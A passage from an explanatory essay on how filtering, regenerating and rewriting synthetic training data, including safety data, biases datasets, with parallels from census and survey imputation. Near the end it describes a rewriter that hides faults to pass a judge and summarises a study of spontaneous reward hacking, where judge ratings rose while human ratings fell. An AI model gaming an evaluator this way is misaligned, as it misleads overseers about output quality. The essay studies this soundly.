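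The failed solutions came from harder problems, and Ahmad and colleagues think this is why they were more useful. The first two selections were the same size, so the amount of data can't explain the difference. On a second benchmark, however, the two copies scored almost the same, 15.34% and 15.53%, so the evidence that failed solutions are more useful is weaker than the evidence that filtering didn't help.

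Singh, Kanade and colleagues (2024) found the opposite for spreadsheet formulas in *An empirical study of validating synthetic data for formula generation*. They collected 7,833 formulas from public Excel workbooks and had GPT-4 describe each one in words, so that they could train models to turn such descriptions into formulas. GPT-4 sometimes described a formula wrongly, so they tried three checks, all of which also used GPT-4. In the first, GPT-4 predicted the formula's output from the description. In the second, it wrote a Python program from the description, and the researchers compared the program's output with the formula's. In the third, it judged whether the description was accurate.

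All three checks removed the more complicated examples. The original formulas used 122 different functions, with an average of 1.03 function calls each. The 4,095 examples that passed the Python check used 95 functions and averaged 0.86 calls. Some of the rejected descriptions were probably fine, but the check worked poorly on Excel functions that have no easy equivalent in Python.

Filtering still helped in most cases. The researchers tested the models on 139 questions from Stack Overflow, a programming forum, and measured how often at least one of five attempts was right. GPT-4 scored 0.36 without fine-tuning, 0.32 after training on all the examples and 0.41 after training on those that passed the Python check. Two other models improved by 0.01 and 0.02, and the fourth fell from 0.16 to 0.14. A difference of 0.01 is little more than one question out of 139, so only GPT-4's improvement is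 large enough to take very seriously.

Another experiment supports filtering more strongly. Singh and colleagues trained the models on 2,266 accepted examples and, separately, on the larger sets of rejected ones. The accepted examples gave better results in 11 of 12 comparisons and tied in the other.

The models trained on filtered data also tended to solve more complicated problems, although they had trained on simpler formulas. They even learned to use a few functions that the filter had removed, such as SUMIF. The researchers suggest that the models already knew these functions from their initial training. If so, removing the examples did little harm.

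The studies also differ in what was wrong with the failures. A program that fails its tests may still contain a long and mostly sensible attempt at a hard problem. A wrong description attached to a formula teaches the model to write that formula when somebody asks for something else. An unsafe reply is more like the wrong description, because it teaches the behaviour the developer wants to prevent. So Ahmad and colleagues' result suggests that the requests behind unsafe replies may be worth keeping, but it isn't a reason to train on the replies themselves.

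Other results are just as mixed. According to *OpenThoughts* (2025), checking the answers in a reasoning dataset may have made a 7-billion-parameter model worse but a 32-billion-parameter one better. *OpenMMReasoner* (2025) tried filtering its examples by difficulty and by length, but both filters reduced performance, which the paper attributes to less varied answers. The final dataset uses neither filter.

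By contrast, *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2025) compared filtered and unfiltered data at each level of difficulty and found that filtering helped most with the hardest maths tasks, raising the success rate from 16% to 23%. If a developer filters each level separately and keeps each level's share of the dataset fixed, the filter can't replace hard problems with easy ones from another level, although it can still favour the easier problems within a level.

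Tong and colleagues suggest a more direct remedy, which is to try more times on the problems where the generator fails more often. In one version of their method, the generator keeps answering until every problem has the same number of correct solutions. In the other, harder problems receive more solutions. Both versions limit the number of attempts. Models trained on these datasets did considerably better than models trained on a similar number of ordinary filtered solutions.

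The method works because a maths model can usually find a right answer eventually. The generator Tong and colleagues used solved 90% of a sample of problems when it had more than 100 attempts at each. A program can check a maths answer against a known one, but a safety classifier can make mistakes, so each extra attempt gives an unsafe draft another chance to pass. After 100 attempts, the developer might have an accepted reply for every hard request, but many could be false accepts.

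Regeneration can still end in discarding when fewer attempts are allowed. The pipeline in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026), which aims to make models less eager to approve of whatever users have done, drops a prompt if no reply passes after five tries. The paper reports how many prompts each model lost this way. Few readers would guess from the finished dataset that prompts were missing, so it would help if other developers reported the number too.

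### Excluding or rewriting unsafe replies

Fang and colleagues made the most direct comparison for safety data. Llama 3 gave harmful replies 4.99% of the time after they excluded the flagged examples and 0.58% after they rewrote them. Each figure is an average over five fine-tuning tasks, including school maths and medical questions, and four sets of safety prompts. They repeated every experiment three times, and the results varied by less than a percentage point on average between repeats, so chance is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

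Chance could explain some of the smaller differences. Exclusion lowered Llama 3's rate by only one percentage point, and the typical standard deviation was about 0.9 points, so it isn't clear that exclusion helped. OLMo 2's rates after exclusion and after rewriting differed by about one standard deviation. OLMo 2 was already safe, and the excluded examples may have added little to its training, as with the spreadsheet formulas.

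Fang and colleagues oversampled the difficult requests, those whose replies WildGuard had flagged, so the large gap for Llama 3 doesn't measure deletion bias alone. For the school maths task, they trained on 7,168 examples, a tenth of which (about 717) were safety data. Up to half of those, or 358, could be refusals of difficult requests. If unsafe replies made up less than 10% of the drafts, as they usually did, random sampling would have supplied fewer than 72 such refusals, and excluding difficult requests left none.

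The experiment therefore compared training data that had none of the difficult cases with data that had several times their natural share. The researchers could have separated the effect of keeping these cases from the effect of overrepresenting them by also testing the rewritten cases at their natural rate. Without that comparison, one can conclude that adding many refusals to difficult requests made Llama 3 much less likely to comply, but not how much of the improvement came from avoiding deletion.

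When the researchers raised the share of safety data in the maths task from 10% to 30%, Llama 3's rate of harmful replies to one set of adversarial prompts rose from 0.86% to 8.07%. They suggest that so much extra data may blur the model's safety boundaries, but they don't fully explain the increase. They compared exclusion with rewriting only at 10%, so the advantage of rewriting might differ at other shares.

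Every rewritten reply was a refusal, even if WildGuard had flagged a harmless exchange by mistake. Some training examples may therefore have taught the model to refuse reasonable requests, and oversampling would have made these examples more common too.

The researchers didn't measure over-refusal, the tendency to refuse harmless requests. Llama 3's accuracy after rewriting was within two points of its accuracy after exclusion on every fine-tuning task, so it evidently hadn't begun to refuse maths problems. But maths problems are very different from harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a novelist's request for a murder scene.

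Part of the improvement may also be specific to what WildGuard flags, because the researchers used it both to select the replies and to score the final models. The drop is too large to dismiss, but a fair test would need a different classifier and a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

*Safety Pretraining* (2025) provides some evidence on both deletion and over-refusal, though from an earlier stage of training. The researchers trained small models (1.7 billion parameters) mostly on web text and scored each text from 0 (safest) to 5 (most harmful). They then gave the models ordinary safety training, fine-tuned them on school maths and measured how often the models complied with harmful requests.

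A model trained on all the text complied with harmful requests 38.8% of the time, while one trained only on texts with a harm score of 0 complied 43.8% of the time. The researchers think the second model did worse because it had seen so little unsafe material. Rewriting the texts with scores of 1 to 3 in a careful, educational style and putting them back reduced the rate to 33.6%. Adding refusals based on the most harmful texts lowered it to 25.1%, and adding lessons about why such behaviour is wrong lowered it to 20.0%.

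The first of these steps is the best evidence here that removing unsafe examples can itself make a model less safe. The later steps are harder to interpret because each one also added new material. The researchers tested for over-refusal with 300 harmless requests about sensitive subjects, and their complete method didn't appear to make the model less helpful. But most of the rejected texts were written by people and varied enormously, so a batch of similar bad replies from one generator might contain much less worth saving.

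### Removing preference pairs or relabelling them

Preference pairs allow a much smaller repair than rewriting. If a check suggests that the wrong reply has the "better" label, the developer can swap the labels and leave the text alone. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared swapping the labels with removing the pair. It tested 13 cleaning methods on four public datasets, some labelled by people and some by models. Ten of the methods were matched in five sets of two. Both methods in a set used the same check to find suspect examples, but one removed them and the other relabelled them.

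They trained Llama 3 on each cleaned dataset and scored its replies with a reward model that had played no part in the cleaning. Removal scored higher than relabelling in 16 of the 20 comparisons. It also beat leaving the data alone in 13 of 20 cases, while relabelling did so in only 3. The most successful check was a majority vote of six reward models, which gave these average scores, where higher is better:

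| Dataset | No cleaning | Suspect pairs removed | Suspect pairs relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

The difference was largest on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, where relabelling was far worse than doing nothing.

To find out why, Yeh and Li read 50 pairs from HelpSteer2 that the vote had marked as unreliable and 50 that it had not. The retained pairs tended to have clear instructions or specific questions. Many of the marked pairs had poor prompts, such as a greeting, a vague question or a request for product descriptions with no information about the products. Models had answered these with generic or invented text, and neither reply was good enough to train on. Some of the marked pairs also had correct labels, which relabelling made wrong.

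Swapping the labels is the smallest possible change to a pair, but it helps only if the labels are wrong. In these pairs, the fault was often in the prompt, and no choice of label could have fixed it. The Spanish software had a similar problem with occupation and industry, where the smallest change could alter the correct answer instead of the mistaken one.

The failures here clearly differed from the passes, so removing them caused deletion bias. But the bias was useful because it made vague prompts rarer. The formula measures the size of a shift, but not whether the shift is good or bad. To judge that, the developer has to look at the data being removed, as Yeh and Li did when they read the suspect pairs.

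Removing more pairs didn't always improve the score. Yeh and Li tested two of the checks by removing between 10% and 40% of pairs, and the best share differed between datasets. On UltraFeedback, removing the 40% rated least reliable by one check lowered the score from 4.11 to 3.73. Two other methods kept 6,000 examples, one selecting for complex prompts and the other for varied prompts. Both improved the score on three of the four datasets, so a filter can also be designed to keep the difficult or unusual examples that most checks tend to remove.

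When Yeh and Li removed only the pairs that all six reward models voted against, the score on PKU-SafeRLHF fell to 3.27, much lower than with no cleaning. This is hard to explain, because removing every pair that a majority voted against, which includes all of these, gave good results. Any single score in the table may therefore be unreliable, though the overall pattern across 20 comparisons is more convincing.

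Yeh and Li also noticed pairs in which both replies suggested something harmful. The six reward models tended to disagree about which reply was better, so the majority vote was more likely than a single judge to remove these pairs. Removing them keeps the harmful replies out of training but also loses prompts known to draw such replies. Writing a safe reply to each prompt would have kept the prompts in the dataset, but the benchmark compared removal only with relabelling.

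## What a repair writes into the data

Repairing a failing record avoids the losses that come with deleting it, but it requires a replacement value. A statistical office might take that value from an average, a donor record or a statistical model. Each method relies on an assumption about the answer it replaces. Anyone who later treats the repaired file as a set of real answers relies on that assumption too, usually without knowing it.

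### How replacement shrinks differences

Suppose an office replaces a share r of a variable's values with the mean of the values that passed. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so the replaced values add nothing to it, and it falls to (1 − r) times its original size. With r = 0.3, the variance falls by 30% and the standard deviation by about 16%. This holds if the values that passed have the same mean and variance as the full set, which is roughly true when errors occur at random.

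Analysts who calculate a margin of error from the repaired file make a second mistake when they divide the reduced variance by the full number of records, although only 70% of the records contain real answers. Together, the two mistakes make the margin of error 30% too small.

Copying values from randomly chosen donors keeps the variance up, but it can still shrink the difference between two groups. Suppose one group averages 60 and another of the same size averages 40. The office replaces 30% of the values in each group and picks donors without regard to group, so the new values average 50 in both. The first group's average falls to 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 50 = 57, the second group's rises to 43, and the gap narrows from 20 points to 14. In general,

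gap after repair = (1 − r) × gap before repair

The formula requires the office to replace the same share of values in both groups. The replaced values must also have been typical of their group, and the donors for the two groups must have the same average. If the variance within each group is 100, the possible methods compare as follows:

| Replacement for 30% of values | Average | Variance | Gap between groups |
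|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 200 | 20 |
| Overall average | 50 | 140 | 14 |
| Random donor from either group | 50 | 200 | 14 |
| Average of the same group | 50 | 170 | 20 |
| Random donor from the same group | 50 | 200 | 20 |

Every row has an average of 50, so an office that compared only averages before and after the repair would notice no change. Using a random donor from the same group preserves all three figures, but the office has to know in advance which groups will matter.

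### Missing earnings and the union wage gap

The US Census Bureau ran into this problem with the Current Population Survey, a monthly household survey that economists use to study wages. By the early 2000s, the Bureau was filling in earnings for about 30% of workers. It gave each of them the pay of another worker with the same schooling, age, occupation, working hours, sex and type of pay, using 14,976 possible combinations of these traits. It didn't match on union membership, so most union members with missing earnings received the pay of a non-member.

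Hirsch and Schumacher (2004), in *Match bias in wage gap estimates due to earnings imputation*, worked out how much of a pay gap disappears in this way. The lost share is

Ωᵤ(1 − ρᵤ) + Ωₙρₙ

where Ωᵤ and Ωₙ are the shares of union and non-union workers with imputed earnings, and ρᵤ and ρₙ are the shares of those workers who get a union donor. If the Bureau imputes earnings for 30% of both groups, and a tenth of the donors for each are union members, the loss is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.30, as in the simpler formula.

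Nearly all of that loss, 0.27, comes from union members who were assigned a non-member's pay. For a small group, the damage therefore depends mostly on how often the Bureau repairs that group's own records. If the Bureau imputed earnings for 40% of union members and 20% of everyone else, it would replace only 22% of all values, but the measured pay gap would shrink by 38%. The same applies to a rare kind of request that often fails a safety check.

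Imputing earnings from mismatched donors had a large effect on published research. *Reconsidering Union Wage Effects* (Hirsch, 2003) estimated a union wage gap of 0.13 log points, or about 14%, for private-sector workers in 2001 when the sample included imputed earnings. Correcting for the mismatched donors raised the estimate to 0.18 log points, or about 20%.

Imputation also created a false trend. The survey's files for 1973 to 1978 left missing earnings blank, but later files included the imputed values. Estimates of the union wage gap dropped sharply after 1978, which puzzled economists until they noticed the change in the files. Hirsch thinks this change accounts for much of the drop.

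Matching on a characteristic doesn't fully solve the problem if the categories are broad. Bollinger and Hirsch (2006), in *Match Bias from Earnings Imputation in the Current Population Survey*, found that imperfect matching on schooling or age flattens earnings differences within each category and creates artificial jumps between categories. It can also exaggerate a difference, as in Bollinger and Hirsch's (2012) example of the GED, a certificate for people who didn't finish high school. Imputation usually gave GED holders with missing earnings the earnings of someone with a regular diploma or some college, which made the certificate look more valuable than it was.

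The simplest remedy is to drop everyone with imputed earnings. In *Using Matched Household and Administrative Data to Measure Response Bias in Earnings*, Bollinger, Hirsch and colleagues list three others: dropping the imputed earners and giving more weight to the kinds of people who often don't report, keeping everyone and applying a correction formula, or imputing the earnings again using every characteristic in the analysis. The four remedies give very similar results in practice, but all assume that people who report their earnings are typical of those with the same measured characteristics who don't.

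*Trouble in the Tails* (Bollinger, Hirsch and colleagues, 2019) linked the survey to Social Security earnings records and rejected this assumption. People with very low or very high earnings were the least likely to report them. Dropping people with imputed earnings made little difference to averages, but among the lowest and highest earners it distorted some pay gaps by sex, race and education by more than 20%.

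Donors can't fix this, because every donor is someone who did report. In the earlier analysis, which covered people working full-time all year, men who hadn't reported their earnings had an average hourly pay of $26.81 in the imputed data and $29.06 in the official records. For women, the averages were $20.22 and $19.31. The gap between men and women was $6.59 in the imputed data and $9.75 in the records, even though the Bureau had matched donors by sex. Among people who had reported their earnings, the gap was $6.18 in their reports and $7.04 in the records.

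Developers who exclude repaired examples from a dataset make a similar trade. They get rid of the rewriter's assumptions, but deletion bias returns.

### Same-sex couples in three US censuses

US census forms ask how each person in a household is related to the householder, usually the person who fills in the form. In 1990 and 2000, no state allowed same-sex marriage, so the Census Bureau treated an answer that listed a husband or wife of the same sex as the householder as a contradiction. Some of these couples were same-sex and thought of themselves as married. Others were a man and a woman, one of whose sex had been marked incorrectly.

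In 1990, the Bureau usually resolved the contradiction by changing the spouse's sex. Gregory Spencer, a Bureau official, said "we simply changed the partner's sex", according to Evans in *Census Scandal*. This turned real same-sex couples into opposite-sex ones and probably led to an undercount of gay and lesbian couples, as Black, Gates and colleagues (2007) point out in *The Measurement of Same-Sex Unmarried Partner Couples in the 2000 U.S. Census*.

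In 2000, when a same-sex couple reported being married, the Bureau kept the reported sexes and changed "husband/wife" to "unmarried partner". *Counting Same-sex Couples* (O'Connell and Lofquist, 2009) gives several reasons. People report their sex more reliably than almost anything else on the form, and a 1996 federal law defined marriage as the union of a man and a woman. The Bureau also had evidence from a trial census, which Fields and Clark (1999) analysed in *Unbinding the Ties*. Same-sex couples who reported being married were older than those who reported being unmarried partners, and more of them lived with their own children. Because the couples who reported being married resembled married couples, the Bureau concluded that they had meant what they wrote, and it chose the closest category it could accept.

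But the same resemblance would appear if many of them were opposite-sex married couples with one spouse's sex marked wrong, and this turned out to be the main explanation. There were more than 50 million opposite-sex married couples, so one marking error per 1,000 couples would create over 50,000 false same-sex couples. The Bureau's 1990 rule had kept most of these errors out of the count, but its 2000 rule did not.

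O'Connell and Feliz (2011), in *Same-sex Couple Household Statistics from the 2010 Census*, estimated the number of errors from first names. They assumed a mistake if at least 95% of people in the state with that name were of the other sex. For 2000 they didn't check individual names, and instead applied the error rates they had found in 2010, so the earlier corrections are rougher:

| Same-sex couples | 2000 count | 2000 corrected | 2010 count | 2010 corrected |
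|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarried partners | 341,014 | 314,052 | 552,620 | 514,735 |
| Spouses | 253,377 | 44,338 | 349,377 | 131,729 |
| Total | 594,391 | 358,390 | 901,997 | 646,464 |

By this estimate, 83% of the couples recorded as same-sex spouses in the 2000 data were really opposite-sex couples. Because of these errors, the number of same-sex spouses appeared to grow by only 38% over the decade in the original counts, but it almost tripled in the corrected ones.

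The inflated count of same-sex couples in 2010 came mainly from a paper form with a confusing layout, which census-takers used at households that hadn't mailed back their questionnaires. According to Pew Research Center (2011), the census-taker had to enter information about the same person on two different pages. These forms produced about 10 false same-sex couples for every 1,000 opposite-sex couples, compared with about 3 for the mailed forms.

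The errors also created a false geographic pattern. In the original 2010 data, a band of southern states from Georgia to New Mexico had unusually high shares of same-sex spouses, although they all prohibited same-sex marriage. After the correction, all of these states were below the national average.

The 2000 repair was hard to detect from outside because the Bureau's public files didn't flag it. The Bureau regarded the change as a consistency edit, not an imputation. However, it also replaced these couples' marital status, and it did flag that change. Black and colleagues used the second flag to find most of the couples affected by the first edit. They then compared how many couples had children at home with figures from the Current Population Survey, in which the interviewer's computer prompts a second question when two spouses have the same sex:

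| Couples with children at home | Male couples | Female couples |
|---|---|---|
| Current Population Survey, 2000 | 9.4% | 19.1% |
| 2000 census, all same-sex couples | 23.2% | 35.4% |
| 2000 census, marital status not replaced | 8.3% | 20.2% |

The survey included only about 100 couples of each kind, but the differences are too large to dismiss. Among female couples whose marital status the Bureau had replaced, 52% had children. Black and colleagues used the couples' ages, education and ethnicity to predict that 55% would have children if all of them were really opposite-sex married couples, and 22% if none were. A simple mixture of the two would have to be about 91% opposite-sex couples to produce 52%. The same calculation for male couples gives about 83%.

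Both of the Bureau's rules were consistent and easy to apply, but each always settled the contradiction in the same direction, so errors that might have gone either way all went one way. Asking the couples again or redesigning the form would have been better. When the Bureau changed the form and the processing of its annual American Community Survey, the estimated number of same-sex spouses fell from 341,000 in 2007 to about 150,000 in 2008.

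### Bias from trimming and capping

Analysts often clean data without looking for a particular error, by setting limits on which values they consider plausible. Deleting the values outside those limits is called *trimming*, and replacing them with the nearest limit is called *capping*, or *winsorizing*.

Bollinger and Chandra (2003) named *Iatrogenic Specification Error* after the medical term for harm caused by treatment. In one test, they generated error-free data from the equation y = 1 + x + u, where u is random noise, so each increase of 1 in x should raise y by 1 on average. Trimming the most extreme 1% of y values at each end made the estimated slope almost 7% too low, and trimming 5% made it nearly 25% too low. Capping 1% at each end lowered it by only 2%.

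Trimming flattens the slope because a high x produces an extremely high y mainly when the noise is high too. Deleting those cases leaves the high values of x with unusually low noise, and the reverse happens at the bottom. When x and y are normally distributed, trimming multiplies the slope by

θ / [1 − (1 − θ)ρ²]

where θ is the share of y's variance that remains after trimming, and ρ² is the share of the original variance that x explains. In this test, 1% trimming gives a θ of about 0.87 and ρ² is 0.5, so the slope falls to about 0.93.

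Capping can do more harm than trimming. When x had a long upper tail, 1% capping made the slope more than 20% too low, a larger error than trimming caused. Leaving the clean data unchanged was better than either.

Cleaning did help when the errors in y exaggerated the true differences, because the flattening cancelled some of the exaggeration. But in that case 1% trimming improved the estimate and 5% made it much worse than no cleaning, so the analyst would need to know the size of the errors to choose the limit. Bollinger and Chandra knew of no variable for which researchers had found such errors, and studies of reported earnings had found the opposite kind. In the 2005 published version, they reported finding no generalizable justification for either procedure.

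Length limits on generated replies can have the same effect. Suppose complicated questions need longer answers. A pipeline that discards the longest 5% of answers is trimming, and one that has a model condense them to the limit is capping. Both weaken the connection in the accepted data between a question's complexity and the length of its answer, so a model trained on that data may answer complicated questions too briefly.

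### What a rewriting model adds to text

Repairs to safety data also tend to go in one direction. *Dirty and Unknown*, Kennickell's study of editing in the Federal Reserve's Survey of Consumer Finances, warns that editing becomes biased if reviewers can spot values that are too large but not values that are too small. A classifier for unsafe replies has this weakness. It flags replies that may help too much but passes needless refusals, so the repairs only make the data more cautious.

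If a developer turns every flagged reply into a refusal, as Fang and colleagues' method does, many of the new refusals may replace sound answers. In the earlier illustration with Wu and colleagues' error rates, about 60% of the new refusals would do so.

Such refusals blur the distinction between harmful and harmless requests that the model should learn. Suppose a dataset has 100 harmful requests about weapons, all refused, and 100 harmless ones, all answered. The refusal rates differ by 100 percentage points. If the classifier wrongly flags 30 of the harmless answers and the developer replaces them with refusals, the difference falls to 70 points. The arithmetic is the same as for the union wage gap, except that here all the errors are among the harmless requests.

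Repairing by category can also produce the pattern that Bollinger and Hirsch found with broad matching. If a rewriter has one instruction for everything labelled "violence", a crime novelist and someone planning an assault will get the same reply. Two similar requests may get very different replies if one is labelled "violence" and the other "history".

A repair's effect on style is harder to notice, because repaired text may be a small part of the dataset but a large part of one kind of reply. Suppose a model rewrites 8% of the replies as refusals that open with the same apology, and another 2% were already refusals. The apology appears in only 8% of the dataset, but in 80% of the refusals. A model trained on this data has little chance to learn other ways to decline a request, such as offering a safer alternative.

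In *Unveiling the Flaws* (2024), Chen, Zhang and colleagues found that a uniform format in synthetic question-and-answer data can cause a model to overfit to the pattern. The model's outputs shift noticeably, and it becomes worse at following instructions. They studied synthetic data in general, not repaired examples, but one rewriter working from one prompt is likely to produce the same uniformity. In Tang and Yen's experiments, rewriting models sometimes added a shift of their own, which suggests that a rewriter can influence more than the format.

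A trained model can also use the rewriter's style as a shortcut, for example if the better reply in every preference pair is a rewrite and the worse one is an original draft. A developer can keep the revisions small and also have the rewriter rephrase some of the worse replies without fixing their faults, so that style no longer shows which reply is better.

Models can learn shortcuts from prompts too. If the developer repairs replies mainly when the request contains a word like "poison", the model may learn to refuse whenever the word appears. Including harmless questions about poisonous plants, with proper answers, makes the word less useful for predicting a refusal.

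Repair is especially likely to alter unusual but valid examples, because a check is more likely to flag them and a rewriter tends to make them more ordinary. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 requests are in slang, the check flags 40% of those 500, and the rewriter puts the flagged ones into standard English. Slang falls from 5% of the requests to 3%, even though no request was removed. In the census, too, Black and colleagues found that the couples whose marital status the Bureau had replaced were disproportionately elderly, Asian, Hispanic, immigrant or non-English-speaking.

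Rewriting can still be worthwhile despite these drawbacks. He, Fan and colleagues (*FiNE*, 2025) used language models both to filter training data and to improve it, after finding that either step alone had limited effect. On AlignBench, a test of how well a model responds to instructions, the developers' own chat version of Yi-1.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, scored 5.20. He and colleagues' version scored 0.35 points lower, while a version trained on an existing public dataset scored 1.08 points lower. On HalluQA, a test of made-up answers, He and colleagues' version beat the chat version by 8.45 points.

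Those scores measure the quality of answers, so a model could do well on both tests and still write every refusal the same way. The *Safety Pretraining* experiment is more relevant here because it compared rewriting harmful web texts with removing them. Rewriting made the models safer than removal did, with no apparent loss of helpfulness. This may be partly because the rewritten texts kept their varied subjects and were explanations instead of refusals.

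### Limiting the rewriter's influence

Random replacement values are better than averages, provided they are consistent with what the office already knows. In the Survey of Consumer Finances, people who won't give an exact amount can give a range. In 2010, 16.6% of those who had, or might have had, a main checking account gave a range for its balance, and only 3.2% gave no usable answer. When someone gives a range, the survey's software draws a random value from it, taking the household's other answers into account.

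For text, the developer can make repairs less uniform by varying the wording of the rewriting prompt, using more than one rewriter, or sampling several repairs and choosing one at random. Always choosing the highest-scoring repair would bring back much of the uniformity. The rewriter also needs the details that distinguish one case from another, such as the purpose of the request, for the same reason that the Census Bureau needed to match donors on union membership. Each additional rewriter is another model to test for hidden traits.

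The developer can also make several complete repairs of the dataset, as Kim and colleagues' method does for survey data. Statisticians call this *multiple imputation*, and combine the results with a formula from Donald Rubin:

total variance = W + (1 + 1/m)B

Here m is the number of repaired datasets, W is the average variance within each result, and B is the variance between the results. Suppose a developer trains one model on each of five repaired datasets, and their rates of harmful replies are 1.8%, 2.0%, 2.2%, 2.4% and 2.6%. The average is 2.2% and B is 0.10. If each rate has a standard error of 0.3 points because the number of test questions is limited, W is 0.09. The total variance is 0.09 + 1.2 × 0.10 = 0.21, so the standard error is about 0.46 points, roughly 50% larger than the standard error for a single model. Some of the variation may come from randomness in training, which the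 developer can measure by training twice on the same dataset. Five training runs may cost too much for a large model, but a smaller model can give a rough estimate.

Flagging every repaired example takes much less work, and it lets others undo or study the repair. Economists could drop imputed earnings from the Current Population Survey only when they knew which values were imputed. The survey's flags identified only about a fifth of them from 1989 to 1993, and it had no valid flags for 1994 and most of 1995. Researchers had to work out some of the missing flags from the unedited answers. The Census Bureau handled this better in 2010, when it planned to include a variable in its public sample identifying same-sex couples who had originally reported being spouses. US government guidelines require an audit trail of changes to survey data.

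With flags and the original drafts, the developer can compare the dataset before and after repair. Averages aren't enough, as the two-group example showed, so the comparison should include the spread of lengths and phrasings, the share of each kind of request, and separate refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests. Since both versions contain the same requests, the developer can also look at individual changes. If the refusal rate for 1,000 harmless requests rises from 5% to 12%, 75 answers may have become refusals while 5 refusals became answers. Someone can read all 80 in an afternoon and decide which changes were right.

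Kennickell compared edited and unedited versions of the 2010 Survey of Consumer Finances data. Experts had reviewed all 6,492 interviews, and Kennickell estimated the distribution of household wealth using various mixtures of the two versions. The results supported reviewing only selected cases. Errors left in some records can also affect the values that software imputes for others, but Kennickell found that this effect was fairly small in this survey. It could be larger for generated text if a rewriter imitates accepted examples, because one bad example that passed the check could then influence hundreds of repairs.

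## Whether a check still means anything after data are repaired to pass it

If a developer regenerates or repairs every failure until it passes, the finished dataset always has a 100% pass rate. A poor generator needs more attempts than a good one, but the final pass rate doesn't reflect the difference.

The check has still kept out many of the faults it can detect, but the developer can't use it again to find out how many it missed. It has already accepted every bad example left in the finished dataset, and it will accept them again, except when an inconsistent judge occasionally gives a different result. This is why it matters that Fang and colleagues used WildGuard both to select replies for rewriting and to score the trained models.

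### Rules that no answer can break

The electronic questionnaires that de Waal warns about have the same problem, since their answers can break fewer rules without being any more accurate.

Suppose a firm has costs of 80 and a profit of 20, and its bookkeeper enters the costs as 800. On a paper form, the bookkeeper also enters the turnover, 100, and the office notices that profit and costs add up to 820 instead. An electronic form that calculates turnover automatically would enter 820. Every return then satisfies the rule that turnover equals profit plus costs, so the office can no longer use that rule to catch the error.

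Checking answers during an interview works better. When the computer reports a contradiction, the interviewer can ask the question again, and de Waal notes that data from computer-assisted interviews often contain fewer errors than data from paper forms. The new answer is useful because the respondent may know the truth. People who fill in a web form alone can get annoyed by repeated error messages and give up, so offices usually leave out some of the rules. Other respondents presumably type whatever makes the message go away. A generator that retries without new information is in much the same position as those respondents.

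A check can also lose its meaning when data are corrected after they arrive. Oliver and Thompson's *Measuring Edit Efficiency in the Economic Directorate of the U.S. Census Bureau* describes software that lets analysts correct a figure and immediately see whether it passes the checks. In the Bureau's annual survey of wholesalers, analysts resolve every failure by hand, so a count of the failures left at the end would provide very little information.

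Oliver and Thompson compare the reported figures with the final, edited ones. They measure what share of the values changed, by how much, and whether an analyst or a program changed them. A value at least 900 times the final one was probably reported in dollars when the form asked for thousands. If a large share of the changes are under 10%, the rules or the analysts' review may be at fault. They also count how many times staff revised a key figure before it reached its final value.

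A developer can record the pass rate of first drafts, the number of attempts each example needed and the amount of text that changed. These records remain informative after repair. For instance, if many examples went from failing to passing when only one or two words changed, the result may depend more on wording than on content.

### What retrying does to the accepted data

Retrying can make a dataset worse even if the check works exactly as well on the tenth draft as on the first. Suppose a check accepts 95% of good drafts and 10% of bad ones. Half of the prompts are easy, and 90% of the drafts for them are good. The other half are hard, and only 20% of the drafts for them are good. The result depends on how many attempts the developer allows:

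| Attempts allowed per prompt | Prompts with an accepted draft | Bad examples among those accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 7.9% |
| 2 | 72% | 10.3% |
| 6 | 92% | 14.2% |
| No limit | 100% | 15.4% |

The share of prompts with an accepted draft rises to 100% while the share of bad examples nearly doubles.

The check keeps the share of bad examples low partly by removing hard prompts, and retrying brings those prompts back. An accepted draft is bad about 30% of the time for a hard prompt and about 1% of the time for an easy one, whether it came from the first attempt or the tenth. But hard prompts supply 24% of the accepted examples when each prompt gets one attempt, and half when retries are unlimited.

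Retrying without a limit may still be worthwhile. With 1,000 hard prompts, it raises the number of good examples from 190 to 704 and the number of bad ones from 80 to 296. A developer who needs hard cases might accept that for harmless question-and-answer data, but probably not for safety data, where a few bad examples can do a lot of damage. In both cases, the developer has to estimate the share of bad examples separately for hard prompts, because most of the problem doesn't show up in the overall figure.

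It helps to record how many drafts each item needed to pass. In this example, easy prompts need 1.2 drafts on average and hard ones need 3.7. Items that needed many drafts are therefore more likely to be bad, so they are the ones to review first.

### When the check explains its verdicts

So far the false-accept rate has stayed at 10%. Repair can raise it, because the rewriting model often sees why the draft failed. Suppose a judge objects that a reply gives step-by-step instructions for forging a doctor's note. The rewriter could remove the instructions, or it could keep them but turn the numbered list into a paragraph and add a warning. The second change might satisfy the judge while leaving the reply just as useful to a forger.

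If g is the share of drafts that are good, a is the share of good drafts that the check accepts, and b is the share of bad drafts that it accepts, then

bad share among accepted = (1 − g)b / [ga + (1 − g)b]

A useful repair raises g. A repair that only hides the fault raises b. Both raise the pass rate, as a comparison of two imaginary rewriters on the hard prompts shows:

| Source of drafts | Good drafts (g) | Bad drafts accepted (b) | Pass rate per attempt | Bad among accepted |
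|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh drafts | 20% | 10% | 27% | 30% |
| Rewriter that fixes faults | 60% | 10% | 61% | 7% |
| Rewriter that hides faults | 20% | 52.5% | 61% | 69% |

The two rewriters have the same pass rate, yet one produces ten times as many bad examples as the other. Real rewriters probably behave partly like each of them, and in that case repair does fairly well under the formula. If a rewriter raises the share of good drafts from 20% to 60%, the accepted examples are still better than those from fresh drafts unless the check starts to accept more than 60% of the bad rewrites.

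The value of b can rise even if nobody trains the rewriter against the check. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), Pan and colleagues had a language model edit essays repeatedly, using ratings and comments from a second copy of the same model. The second copy's ratings went up, but human readers' ratings levelled off or fell. Model size and the amount of context the two copies shared both affected how far the ratings diverged. These models are now old, and an essay has no clear right answer, so the size of the effect may not carry over to safety data. But using one model as both writer and judge is still common.

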